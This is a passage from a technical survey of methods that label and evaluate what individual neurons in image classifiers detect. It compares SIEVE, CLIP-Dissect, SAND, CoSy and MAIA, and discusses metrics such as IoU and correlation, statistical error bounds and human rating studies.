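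SIEVE, which Ji and colleagues published in March 2026, uses location to propose labels and an experiment to check them. It keeps only neurons whose strongest responses are well above their typical response, and crops each neuron's top 20 images to the most active region. It groups the crops, so that a polysemantic neuron can have several labels, and CLIP picks two concepts for each group. An image generator then draws each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that produce a response as high as the neuron's top 1% of responses in the probing set. For one neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

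SIEVE's average rate on ResNet-50 was 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, but the two figures are not directly comparable because SIEVE discards every label with a below-average rate and then recalculates the average. For example, if four labels had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the last two would raise the average from 0.55 to 0.85 without improving any label. Without its checking step, SIEVE averaged 73%. Part of its remaining lead over CLIP-Dissect may come from leaving out neurons with no clear preference.

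Discarding doubtful labels helps anyone who has to rely on the rest. But it can't filter out a label such as "zebra" for a stripe detector, because the stripes in the generated zebra images would activate the neuron.

### Working through the stripes case

When a neuron's top images are all zebras, three test pictures can separate most explanations of what it detects: a zebra with a plain brown coat instead of stripes and everything else unchanged, a person indoors in a striped shirt, and a flat pattern of stripes that fills the frame. A response could count as high if it falls in the top 1% of the neuron's responses to the probing set.

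| Zebra without stripes | Striped shirt | Stripes alone | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | "Stripes" |
| Low | Low | Low | "Zebra": the neuron needs the stripes, but they are not enough |
| High | Low | Low | "Horse" or "grassland" |
| High | High | High | "Stripes OR horse", or an edit that left some stripes behind |
| Low | High | Low | "Striped fabric", or drawn stripes of the wrong width |
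| Low | Low | High | A regular pattern that has to cover a large area |

The next picture to test depends on the results so far. If the plain zebra still produces a high response, moving it to a car park would show whether the neuron detects "horse" or "grassland". If all three responses are low, the neuron may respond poorly to artificial images, so the next picture should be a generated one of an ordinary zebra. A picture with red and white stripes would show whether the neuron responds only when the stripes are black and white.

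The responses have to come from the activation map, not its mean. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 wherever there are stripes and 0 elsewhere. In a 7 by 7 map, a zebra covering 25 positions gives a mean of 5.1, and a striped shirt covering 5 positions gives a mean of 1.0. Someone who looked only at the means could conclude that the neuron responds more strongly to zebra stripes, although it outputs 10 for the stripes in both images.

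The plain zebra is the hardest of the three to make. MAIA's image editor handled instructions like "remove the stripes" badly, and Rott Shaham and colleagues found that asking for a replacement, such as a plain brown coat, worked better. The flat pattern needs no image generator, because a few lines of code can draw stripes at a range of widths and angles. Varying the width matters in early layers, where a stripe wider than the receptive field appears only as an edge.

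### Which errors each approach can fix

Masks, contrast images and edited pictures fail in different circumstances.

| Neuron and likely error | Masking | Contrast images | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, labelled "zebra" | No, the coat is the same pixels | Yes, with plain horses | Yes |
| Collar, labelled "dog" | Only partly, because a Layer 4 map is too coarse | Yes, with dogs that have no collar | Yes |
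| Wheel, labelled "car" | Yes | Seldom, because most cars have visible wheels | Yes, if the editor removes the wheels cleanly |
| Small pattern in a corner, missed | Yes, if CLIP recognises the fragment | No, if CLIP's embedding barely reflects it | Yes, once someone has thought of the pattern |
| Grass near animals, labelled "grass" | No, it hides the animals | Partly | Yes, by removing the animals and then the grass |

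For the wheel detector, the images that most resemble the top images but produce a weak response might be boats or street scenes. These contain neither wheels nor a car, so subtracting what they share with the top images leaves "car" and "wheel" as equally plausible labels. A mask separates the two in any photograph where the wheels are visible, without needing another image.

Neither masking nor projection labels the grass neuron correctly. A mask shows only the grass. CSP would probably pick pictures of empty fields as contrasts, which would remove the grass and leave "animals". An agent that removed the grass and the animals separately would find that the response disappears both times. It could then write "grass surrounding animals", which Rott Shaham and colleagues give as an example of a good label in MAIA's instructions.

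## Testing whether a label is correct

A labelling method returns its best match even when no concept in the set fits the neuron, so the label needs a separate test. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 19 studies that tested labels in seemingly different ways and found that nearly all the tests measure how well two vectors agree. The activation vector lists how strongly the neuron responds to each image, and the concept vector lists whether the label applies to each image.

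A label passes if it predicts which images activate the neuron and which do not. It can pass without describing how the neuron affects the rest of the network. For example, two neurons could respond to the same images but make the network more likely to predict different classes, and the same label would pass for both. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a neuron's effect on the output as important as what activates it, but leave that effect to other tests.

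| Test or score | Measure of agreement | Source of the concept vector | One entry for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether a label fits the top images | Recall | The raters | Image |
| Network Dissection | IoU | Hand-drawn masks | Pixel |
| INVERT | AUC | Human labels for whole images | Image |
| Linear Explanations | Correlation | SigLIP | Image |
| *CoSy* | AUC and difference in average response | Prompts for generated images | Image |
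| SAND | Precision | Prompts for generated images | Image |
| MAIA | Difference in average response | Prompts for generated images | Image |

Some labelling methods use one of these scores to choose the label. INVERT, for example, picks the label with the highest AUC, so a high AUC on the same images is weak evidence that the label is right. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on images that the labelling method has not used.

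### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

Recall, precision and IoU need yes-or-no entries. The test therefore counts the neuron as active on a fixed share of images, such as its top 5%, and counts a concept as present if its probability is at least 0.5. With $a$ for the activation vector and $c$ for the concept vector, the measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert_1}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert_1}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert_1 + \lVert c \rVert_1 - a \cdot c}$$

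Here $a \cdot c$ is the number of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the number where the neuron is active, and $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the number where the concept is present. Recall is thus the share of images that activate the neuron which also contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. Some papers, including the one by Yan and colleagues, swap the two names.

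Correlation uses the original values, so it needs no threshold:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_c}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\mu$ is the average of a vector and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation.

The measures disagree about the neuron from the first toy example, which responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

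| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal" because it doesn't count the animals that fail to activate the neuron. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat" because it doesn't count the active images that those labels leave out. IoU and correlation are each perfect only for "pet". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six images show an animal, so its concept vector is constant.

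### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests of the measures. The missing-labels test randomly changes half of the 1s in the correct concept vector to 0s, which imitates a label that is too specific, such as "dog" for the pet neuron. The extra-labels test randomly changes 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has doubled, which imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal". A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

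For example, suppose that a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and that the correct label applies to exactly those 100.

| Measure | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

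Accuracy barely changes because it depends mostly on the 9,900 images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. A label that applied to no images would still be 99% accurate. The drop in accuracy is smaller for rarer concepts.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight groups of neurons and similar units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and recorded how often the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a measure had to show this drop for more than 90% of neurons in every case.

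Another experiment used neurons whose concepts were already known, mostly output neurons. It paired each neuron with correct and incorrect labels, scored the pairs, and checked whether the correct ones scored higher. In the table's last column, 1 means every correct pair scored above every incorrect one, and random guessing would give a value close to 0.

Some of the measures need a short definition:

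- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at different thresholds.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active images and the accuracy on inactive ones.
- Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values.
- MAD is the difference between the neuron's average response with the concept and its average response without it.
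- Inverse measures treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept, instead of the other way round. INVERT's AUC is one of these.
- "Top and random" means that half the test images come from the neuron's strongest responses and half are random.

| Measure | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Passes | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes | 0.877 |
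| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes | 0.814 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | No | 0.809 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No | 0.804 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | No | 0.800 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No | 0.757 |
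| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No | 0.695 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | No | 0.690 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top and random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No | 0.661 |
| Spearman, top and random | 80.0% | 59.8% | No | 0.342 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No | 0.085 |

Recall scores 0% on extra labels because adding labels never lowers it. With missing labels, precision falls about half the time because removing labels at random is as likely to raise precision as to lower it. Oikarinen and colleagues call WPMI and inverse AUPRC borderline. WPMI's result depends on its settings, and inverse AUPRC failed only for simulated concepts that appear in about half of all images.

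Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Many more measures passed on a set of bird photographs in which every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. An ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of its validation set. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, the same measures did well.

Correlation is the best choice on this evidence, probably because it takes into account how strongly a neuron responds. Cosine similarity is nearly as good, but its score on known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every response in one network, while correlation's score did not change. Adding a constant should not affect the score, because the next layer can easily cancel it out.

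Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The tests add and remove labels at random or according to a hierarchy of categories. Labelling a neuron with a concept that merely co-occurs with the correct one is a more systematic error, and even correlation can fail to detect this error.

### Why ratings of top images measure only recall

In the most common test, raters look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits. The share of these images that fit the label is the neuron's recall. Raters never see images that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, so they can't tell when a label is too general.

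Raters can give full marks to a label that is too broad. Suppose the neuron that responds to grass near animals is active on 100 of 50,000 images, and 5,000 of the 50,000 contain grass. All 100 active images show grass, so raters would give the label "grass" full marks. But the neuron is active on only 100 of the 5,000 grass images, so the label's precision is 100 / 5,000 = 0.02, and its IoU is also 0.02.

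Many studies collect one judgement about the whole group of images, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a less precise way of judging each image separately. *CoSy* adds that the top images are those that produce a neuron's strongest responses, so they may not represent its usual behaviour.

Researchers use top images largely because rating them takes little work. A rater can look at 15 images per neuron but not 50,000, and most answers for a random image would be "no". Adding some random images doesn't solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 images from a neuron's top 0.2% and 25 at random, and correlation computed on those 50 images failed the extra-labels test. If a label wrongly covers an extra 1% of all images, 25 random images will usually include none of them.

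Weighting the random images more heavily would correct this bias, but 25 images would still give a noisy result. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study whose measure passes both tests.

Another approach is to compare the label with a description people wrote for the same neuron, as Hernandez and colleagues did for MILAN. This assumes that each neuron has one correct description. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many do, since some neurons are polysemantic and others respond to patterns that have no name.

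### Output neurons, whose class is known

Tests on output neurons avoid human judgement and give a clear error rate. In one such test, CLIP-Dissect picked the right ImageNet class name for 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on the Places365 scene dataset. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. Only 267 of the 365 class names appear in Broden, so the comparison covers only the neurons for those classes. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of them (155 neurons) and Network Dissection for 44% (117 neurons), even though only Network Dissection had access to Broden's human labels.

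Exact matching counts a near-synonym of the correct label as an error. When labels were scored by similarity in meaning instead, the gap between the methods was smaller, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.70 and Network Dissection at 0.67. Some of Network Dissection's extra errors under exact matching were therefore probably close in meaning to the correct label.

These results provide little evidence about what CLIP-Dissect loses by pooling, because an output neuron has no activation map to average. A method that handled position badly could still score 100%. The lack of a map also puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, as it did in the comparison with INVERT.

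The list of class names also makes the ImageNet test easier. Oikarinen and colleagues found that recall scored 0.999 at separating correct labels from incorrect ones when the list contained only ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet treats its classes as separate, so a label from that list is hardly ever too general. When they added 400 broader categories, recall's score fell to 0.08, while correlation's fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. CLIP-Dissect's 95% similarly comes from a list that includes "zebra" but not "stripes" or "animal".

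Training also pushes an output neuron to match a named class, but a neuron in an earlier layer may detect something that has no name. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the two kinds of neuron may differ systematically.

A better test of position would use output neurons that have maps, like those in two of INVERT's test networks, but that detect materials or parts instead of whole objects. A method that confuses "wheel" with "car" would then score lower.

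### CoSy and activation fraction

Generated images make it possible to test any label, including labels for neurons in the middle of a network. *CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, works in three steps:

1. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, makes pictures from the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. The program averages each activation map to one number.
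3. The program compares the neuron's responses to the two sets.

It reports two scores. One is AUC, calculated as in INVERT but with the generated pictures as the images that contain the concept. The other is MAD, here measured in standard deviations of the control responses:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{\sigma(A_0)}$$

where $A_0$ holds the responses to the control images and $A_1$ the responses to the generated ones.

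CoSy tested its procedure on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct class names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. On ResNet-18, the average MAD was 6.46 for correct names and −0.11 for random ones. The neurons responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same class, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones.

These checks show that the scores can separate a correct label from a random one, but choosing between "zebra" and "stripes" is much harder. Output neurons are again an easy case because they have no map. For a convolutional neuron, the averaging in step 2 discards the position of the response, so the test has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates. A control image that activates the neuron weakly everywhere can outrank an image where the neuron responds strongly to a small collar, which would lower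 the score of the correct label "collar".

Srinivas and colleagues test SAND with a simpler score, the activation fraction, which is defined the same way as SIEVE's activation rate. It is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron strongly enough to rank in the top 1% of ordinary images. A stricter version uses the top 0.1%. Pictures unrelated to what the neuron detects should therefore score about 0.01 on the first version and 0.001 on the stricter one.

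A correct label may also score badly because the image generator draws the wrong thing. This can happen with labels for colours or textures, since abstract labels such as "white objects" are difficult to turn into pictures.

### Why generated images favour specific labels

The activation fraction is a form of precision, because it measures how often pictures of the concept activate the neuron. It doesn't include the other images that activate the neuron, so a label can score well while describing only part of what the neuron detects.

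For example, suppose half of a stripe detector's top images show zebras and the other half show striped shirts. The generator draws 50 pictures for each candidate label. All 50 zebra pictures activate the neuron, but only 45 of the "stripes" pictures do, because the stripes in the other five are too fine. The wrong label, "zebra", therefore scores higher (1.0) than "stripes" (0.9).

*CoSy* has the same bias for a related reason. Its concept vector is 1 for pictures generated from the label and 0 for every control image, even those that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the vector is therefore always missing some positive labels. Missing labels have little effect on AUC and MAD, so they don't spoil the scores, but for the same reason these metrics hardly penalise a label for being too specific.

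One remedy is to combine precision on generated pictures with recall on real ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, "zebra" fits half of the top images and gets a combined score of 0.67, while "stripes" fits all of them and gets 0.95. This also uses human raters efficiently, since the top images are enough to measure recall.

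Oikarinen and colleagues suggest another remedy, having a model estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the control images. However, neither remedy helps if all the top images show zebras. Recall is then 1 for both labels, and "zebra" again scores higher because its precision is higher.

### Scoring whole images or pixels

Like pooled labelling methods, tests based on whole images cannot tell apart two concepts that always appear together, whichever measure they use. Scoring each pixel separately can distinguish them.

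Suppose a probing set has two images of eight pixels each. One shows a car that covers four pixels, one of which is a wheel, and the other shows an empty road. The neuron is active only on the wheel.

| Measure | Whole images: "car" | Whole images: "wheel" | Pixels: "car" | Pixels: "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
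| Correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

With pixel scores, "wheel" does better on every measure except recall, which still can't detect a label that is too general. A test therefore needs both a suitable measure and information about position.

Pixel scores also need a mask for every concept, which can come from a segmentation model like those La Rosa and Gilpin used. If the model's mask for "wheel" spills onto the bodywork, the correct label gets a lower score. Using the same masks to choose and test a label would also hide any mistakes in the masks.

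Edited images can also distinguish between labels with equal scores, including labels for concepts that cover the same pixels, such as "zebra" and "stripes". Suppose a wheel detector is active on 60 photographs of cars, all with visible wheels. "Car" and "wheel" both have an IoU of 1 if no other image shows either. If someone adds 20 copies with the wheels removed and the neuron does not respond to them, the IoU for "car" falls to 60 / 80 = 0.75, while "wheel" stays at 1.

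The size of this gap depends on how many edited images the tester adds. With one edited copy instead of 20, "car" would score 60 / 61 = 0.98, although the neuron behaves the same way. The drop in the neuron's response when the wheels are removed is a more informative measure. Removing something else of a similar size, such as a door, would show whether the neuron reacts to the editing itself.

### How many images a reliable score needs

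The error margins that Yan and colleagues calculated come from a general guarantee about the gap between a label's measured score and its true score on all images of the same kind. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following holds for every concept in the set $C$ at once:

$$\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c) - \mathrm{sim}(f, c)\bigr| \le r\!\left(f, D, \frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The function $r$ depends on the measure and on the probing set $D$. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts widens the margin, which is needed because a longer list of concepts makes it more likely that some wrong label scores well by luck.

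For AUC, which Yan and colleagues call AUROC, the margin is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1 - \rho)\,|D|}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. With 20,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $2|C|/\delta$ is 800,000, and its natural logarithm is 13.6. With 50,000 images and a concept that appears in 10% of them, $r = \sqrt{13.6 / 9{,}000} \approx 0.04$. If the concept appears in only 0.1% of them, $r = \sqrt{13.6 / 99.9} \approx 0.37$.

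| Images with the concept | Margin for 20,000 concepts | Margin for one label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 500 (1%) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 0.37 | 0.19 |

A label for a rare concept could therefore have a measured AUC of 0.95 and a true AUC as low as 0.58, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated label. Reducing the margin for such a concept to 0.04 would take about 4.5 million images. If a label is tested on new images after a method has chosen it, the test has to allow for only one concept, and the margin is about half as wide, as the last column shows.

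The margins double when estimating how far the chosen label falls short of the best one, because the measured score may be too high for the chosen label and too low for the best one. The shortfall could therefore be 0.08 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.74 for one in 0.1%.

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. To see how the measures behave in practice, Yan and colleagues drew 1,000 random datasets from an artificial neuron and a concept found in 0.1% of images. The estimates of AUC and precision had much larger errors than those of IoU and recall. (These are the names as defined above, which Yan and colleagues swap.)

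Accuracy had the smallest estimation errors, but it fails both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, so a measure that is easy to estimate can still be poor at recognising the correct label.

The guarantee assumes that the images are independent random samples. It doesn't cover images of a different kind, such as drawings when the probing set contains photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing, so scoring each pixel doesn't turn 50,000 images into millions of independent samples. The guarantee also doesn't protect against errors in the concept vector, such as CLIP giving every striped image too high a score for "zebra".

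### Bootstrap Explanation

Yan and colleagues also provide a way to check whether a label depends on which images happen to be in the probing set. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling method:

1. Draw a new set of the same size from the probing set at random, allowing images to repeat.
2. Run the labelling method on the new set and record the label.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times, and count how often each label appears.
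4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a list until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

For example, 100 runs might return "zebra" 60 times, "stripes" 30 times, "striped" 6 times and "savanna" 4 times. The first two labels account for 90 runs and the first three for 96, so the list is "zebra", "stripes" and "striped". A user who saw only the most frequent label would not know that "stripes" was a serious alternative.

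Running CLIP-Dissect repeatedly takes less time than it might seem, because the target network and CLIP need to process each image only once. For the ConvNeXt-base network and Broden's concepts, 100 runs added 65 seconds to the 212 seconds needed to process the images. With 20,000 words instead, the runs took 349 seconds and processing the images took 278.

Yan and colleagues prove that the list is likely to include the correct label under certain conditions. The correct label must be in the concept set, and its true score must exceed every other label's by at least some gap $\Delta$. They define $p$, a limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label, by

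$$r\!\left(f, D, \frac{p}{|C|}\right) = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

If $K$ is the number of runs and $k$ is the number that the list $S$ accounts for, the guarantee for the correct label $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1 - p)^{K-i}$$

If 95 of 100 runs return a label on the list, the formula gives 99.7% when $p$ is 1%, but only 44% when $p$ is 5%. These values are lower than they need to be. If the correct label were not on the list, at most five runs could have returned it, so at least 95 would have been wrong. With $p$ at 5%, that would be extremely unlikely, provided the runs were independent.

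The guarantee's conditions are a bigger problem than its formula. With 50,000 images, 20,000 words and concepts found in 0.1% of the images, $p$ is 1% only if the correct label's AUC is at least 0.78 higher than every other label's. Labels such as "zebra" and "stripes" will usually have much closer scores, so the guarantee doesn't help in choosing between them.

The runs are also less independent than the proof assumes, because they all reuse the same images. If nearly every striped thing in the probing set is a zebra, all 100 runs may return "zebra" for a stripe detector.

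A list can be long just because the concept set contains near-synonyms, such as "sea", "ocean" and "seawater", and the neuron may still be easy to label. If the list contains distinct concepts, such as "sea", "blue" and "snorkelling", finding out which of them the neuron detects requires new test images, such as a picture of a blue wall.

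## How the methods compare from early to late layers

CLIP-Dissect's published errors, such as labelling a stripe detector "zebra", come mostly from early layers, but people rated its labels highest in the first layer. Oikarinen and Weng collected two sets of ratings, both covering ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the smaller study, two evaluators looked at the top ten images for each of 50 random neurons per layer. A label got 1 point if it described most of the images well, 0.5 if it described about half of them or was slightly off, and 0 otherwise. In the larger study, three online workers rated each label from 1 to 5, for up to 200 neurons per layer.

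| | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-50, workers (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| ResNet-18, workers (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

With 50 neurons per layer, the evaluators' scores have standard errors of up to about 0.07. The gap between ResNet-50's first convolution and its Layer 2 is therefore probably real, but the differences between Layers 1, 3 and 4 could be due to chance.

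The workers' average score of 3.57 out of 5 for CLIP-Dissect's labels is less impressive given that labels drawn at random from the word list scored 2.61. If a worthless label scores 2.61, CLIP-Dissect's labels are only about 40% of the way from worthless to perfect.

### Why the first layer scored so well

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that neurons in the earliest and latest layers detect clear low-level or high-level concepts, while those in the middle layers are harder to describe. The ratings thus depend on the neurons as well as on the method. Many first-layer neurons detect a colour, and a label such as "red" is easy to get right. Ranking images by their mean response also helps with these neurons, because it favours images filled with the colour.

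The raters also couldn't notice some of the errors, because they saw the top images but not the regions where the neuron was active. If all ten images show underwater scenes, "underwater" fits them all and gets full marks, even if the neuron only detects blue. Raters could catch the label "zebra" on a stripe detector only if some of the images showed other striped things. They had a better chance of catching a wrong label on a white-background detector, whose top images may have nothing in common except the background.

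Raters who saw only the image patches that activated AlexNet's neurons, instead of whole images, approved only 37% of Network Dissection's labels in the first layer. The network and the labelling method also differed, so the patches may not explain the low approval rate. A fair test would show people the same CLIP-Dissect labels, once with whole images and once with only the active regions.

CLIP-Dissect's similarity score can help identify bad labels. Evaluators gave an average rating of 0.75 to the labels of neurons with a SoftWPMI score above 0.16, and 0.53 to the rest. About 78% of ResNet-50's neurons passed this cut-off. However, the score would not flag the label "zebra" on a stripe detector whose top images are all zebras, because the label fits those images very well.

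### SAND's test with generated images

Srinivas and colleagues measured the quality of SAND's labels with human evaluation. Because that is slow and expensive, they also ran an automated test comparing four methods layer by layer on ResNet-50. The table gives the stricter version of the activation fraction, which counts only generated pictures that reach the top 0.1% of the neuron's activations.

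| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.177 ± 0.028 | 0.110 ± 0.019 | 0.091 ± 0.027 | 0.119 ± 0.029 |
| MILAN | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.080 ± 0.018 | 0.077 ± 0.021 | 0.082 ± 0.026 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.154 ± 0.032 | 0.143 ± 0.025 | 0.102 ± 0.020 | 0.228 ± 0.033 |
| SAND | 0.239 ± 0.040 | 0.158 ± 0.023 | 0.149 ± 0.031 | 0.381 ± 0.043 |

SAND has the highest score in every layer, but it is clearly ahead of both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection only in Layer 4. In Layer 1, it leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.085 and Network Dissection by 0.062, each with a standard error of about 0.05. Its leads in Layers 2 and 3 are also less than two standard errors. Averaged over these three layers, its lead over each method is about 0.05, or roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive evidence of a real difference.

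SAND's lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.153 in Layer 4, nearly twice its lead in Layer 1. The relative leads are closer, with SAND scoring 55% higher than CLIP-Dissect in Layer 1 and 67% higher in Layer 4. The results therefore don't show that knowing the location matters most in early layers, where it should help most if it helped mainly with colours and textures.

Some of the differences could come from the concepts available to each method. SAND had more than 190,000 concepts, Network Dissection is limited to Broden's 1,197, and MILAN writes its own descriptions. CLIP-Dissect was also at a disadvantage if it used its usual 20,000 single words. A longer list probably helps most in Layer 4, because neurons there respond to things with specific names, and specific labels score higher in tests with generated images.

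The prompts may also have lowered the scores in early layers. Srinivas and colleagues inserted each label into ten phrases, including "… in action", "… in its element" and "Spotlight on …". These phrases suit a label like "dog" better than "chequered" or "blue", so pictures generated from a correct texture or colour label may not show that texture or colour clearly.

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect score nearly the same in Layer 1, but in Layer 4 Network Dissection scores about half as high as CLIP-Dissect, a difference of 2.5 standard errors.

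### People compare four labels for each neuron

Bai and colleagues tested Describe-and-Dissect against three older methods. Online workers saw the ten images that most activated a neuron, along with one label from each of the four methods. They rated each label from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Three workers judged each neuron, and the study covered 200 neurons in each of Layers 1 to 4 of a ResNet-50 and 50 in each of the same layers of a ResNet-18.

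| Method | ResNet-50: rating | ResNet-50: picked as best | ResNet-18: rating | ResNet-18: picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect won by a wide margin on both networks, but these figures are averages over the four layers, so they don't show whether it won in each. In the smaller test of its last step, its labels did worst in Layer 1, with a rating of 3.54, against 4.13 in Layer 4. But in another test, which left out neurons that the raters considered uninterpretable, the ratings were 3.77 in Layer 1 and 3.78 in Layer 4. The lower Layer 1 rating in the smaller test may therefore be partly due to neurons that nobody could have labelled well.

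Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's favourite label was not among those they had rated highest. They also point out that their choice of images may have affected the results. They showed workers the images with the highest mean activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, but images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

A bigger problem is that the workers judged labels only by the top images, so the study measures recall. One neuron's four labels were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". If all ten images show blinds, workers can't tell whether the neuron responds only to blinds or to any grid. Broad labels also score well on recall, and Describe-and-Dissect tends to produce phrases like "patterned items" when a neuron has no clear meaning.

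Even with cropping, Describe-and-Dissect can miss the part that a neuron detects. Bai and colleagues describe a Layer 3 neuron that probably detects animal ears. The method's label left out the ears and added that the animals were resting.

### Sampling beyond the top images

A human study could avoid these problems by measuring correlation over the whole probing set, but having three people check 50,000 images for a single label would cost about $600. A small random sample would cost less but can miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

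Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, solved this with importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of the study, draws image $x_i$ with probability

$$q(x_i) = 0.8\, \frac{|\bar{a}_i\, \bar{c}_i|}{\sum_j |\bar{a}_j\, \bar{c}_j|} + \frac{0.2}{n}$$

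Here $n$ is the number of images, $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's response and $\bar{c}_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present. The bars mean that both values are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Most of the sampled images therefore have an unusual response or concept value. Each image gets a weight of $1 / (n\, q(x_i))$, so an image that is 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random sample counts for a hundredth as much. The second term gives every image some chance of selection and prevents any weight from exceeding 5.

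The workers also made mistakes on about 23% of images. Instead of taking a majority vote, the study calculated the probability that the concept was present. If $y$ out of $m$ workers say yes, this is

$$P = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}\,(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

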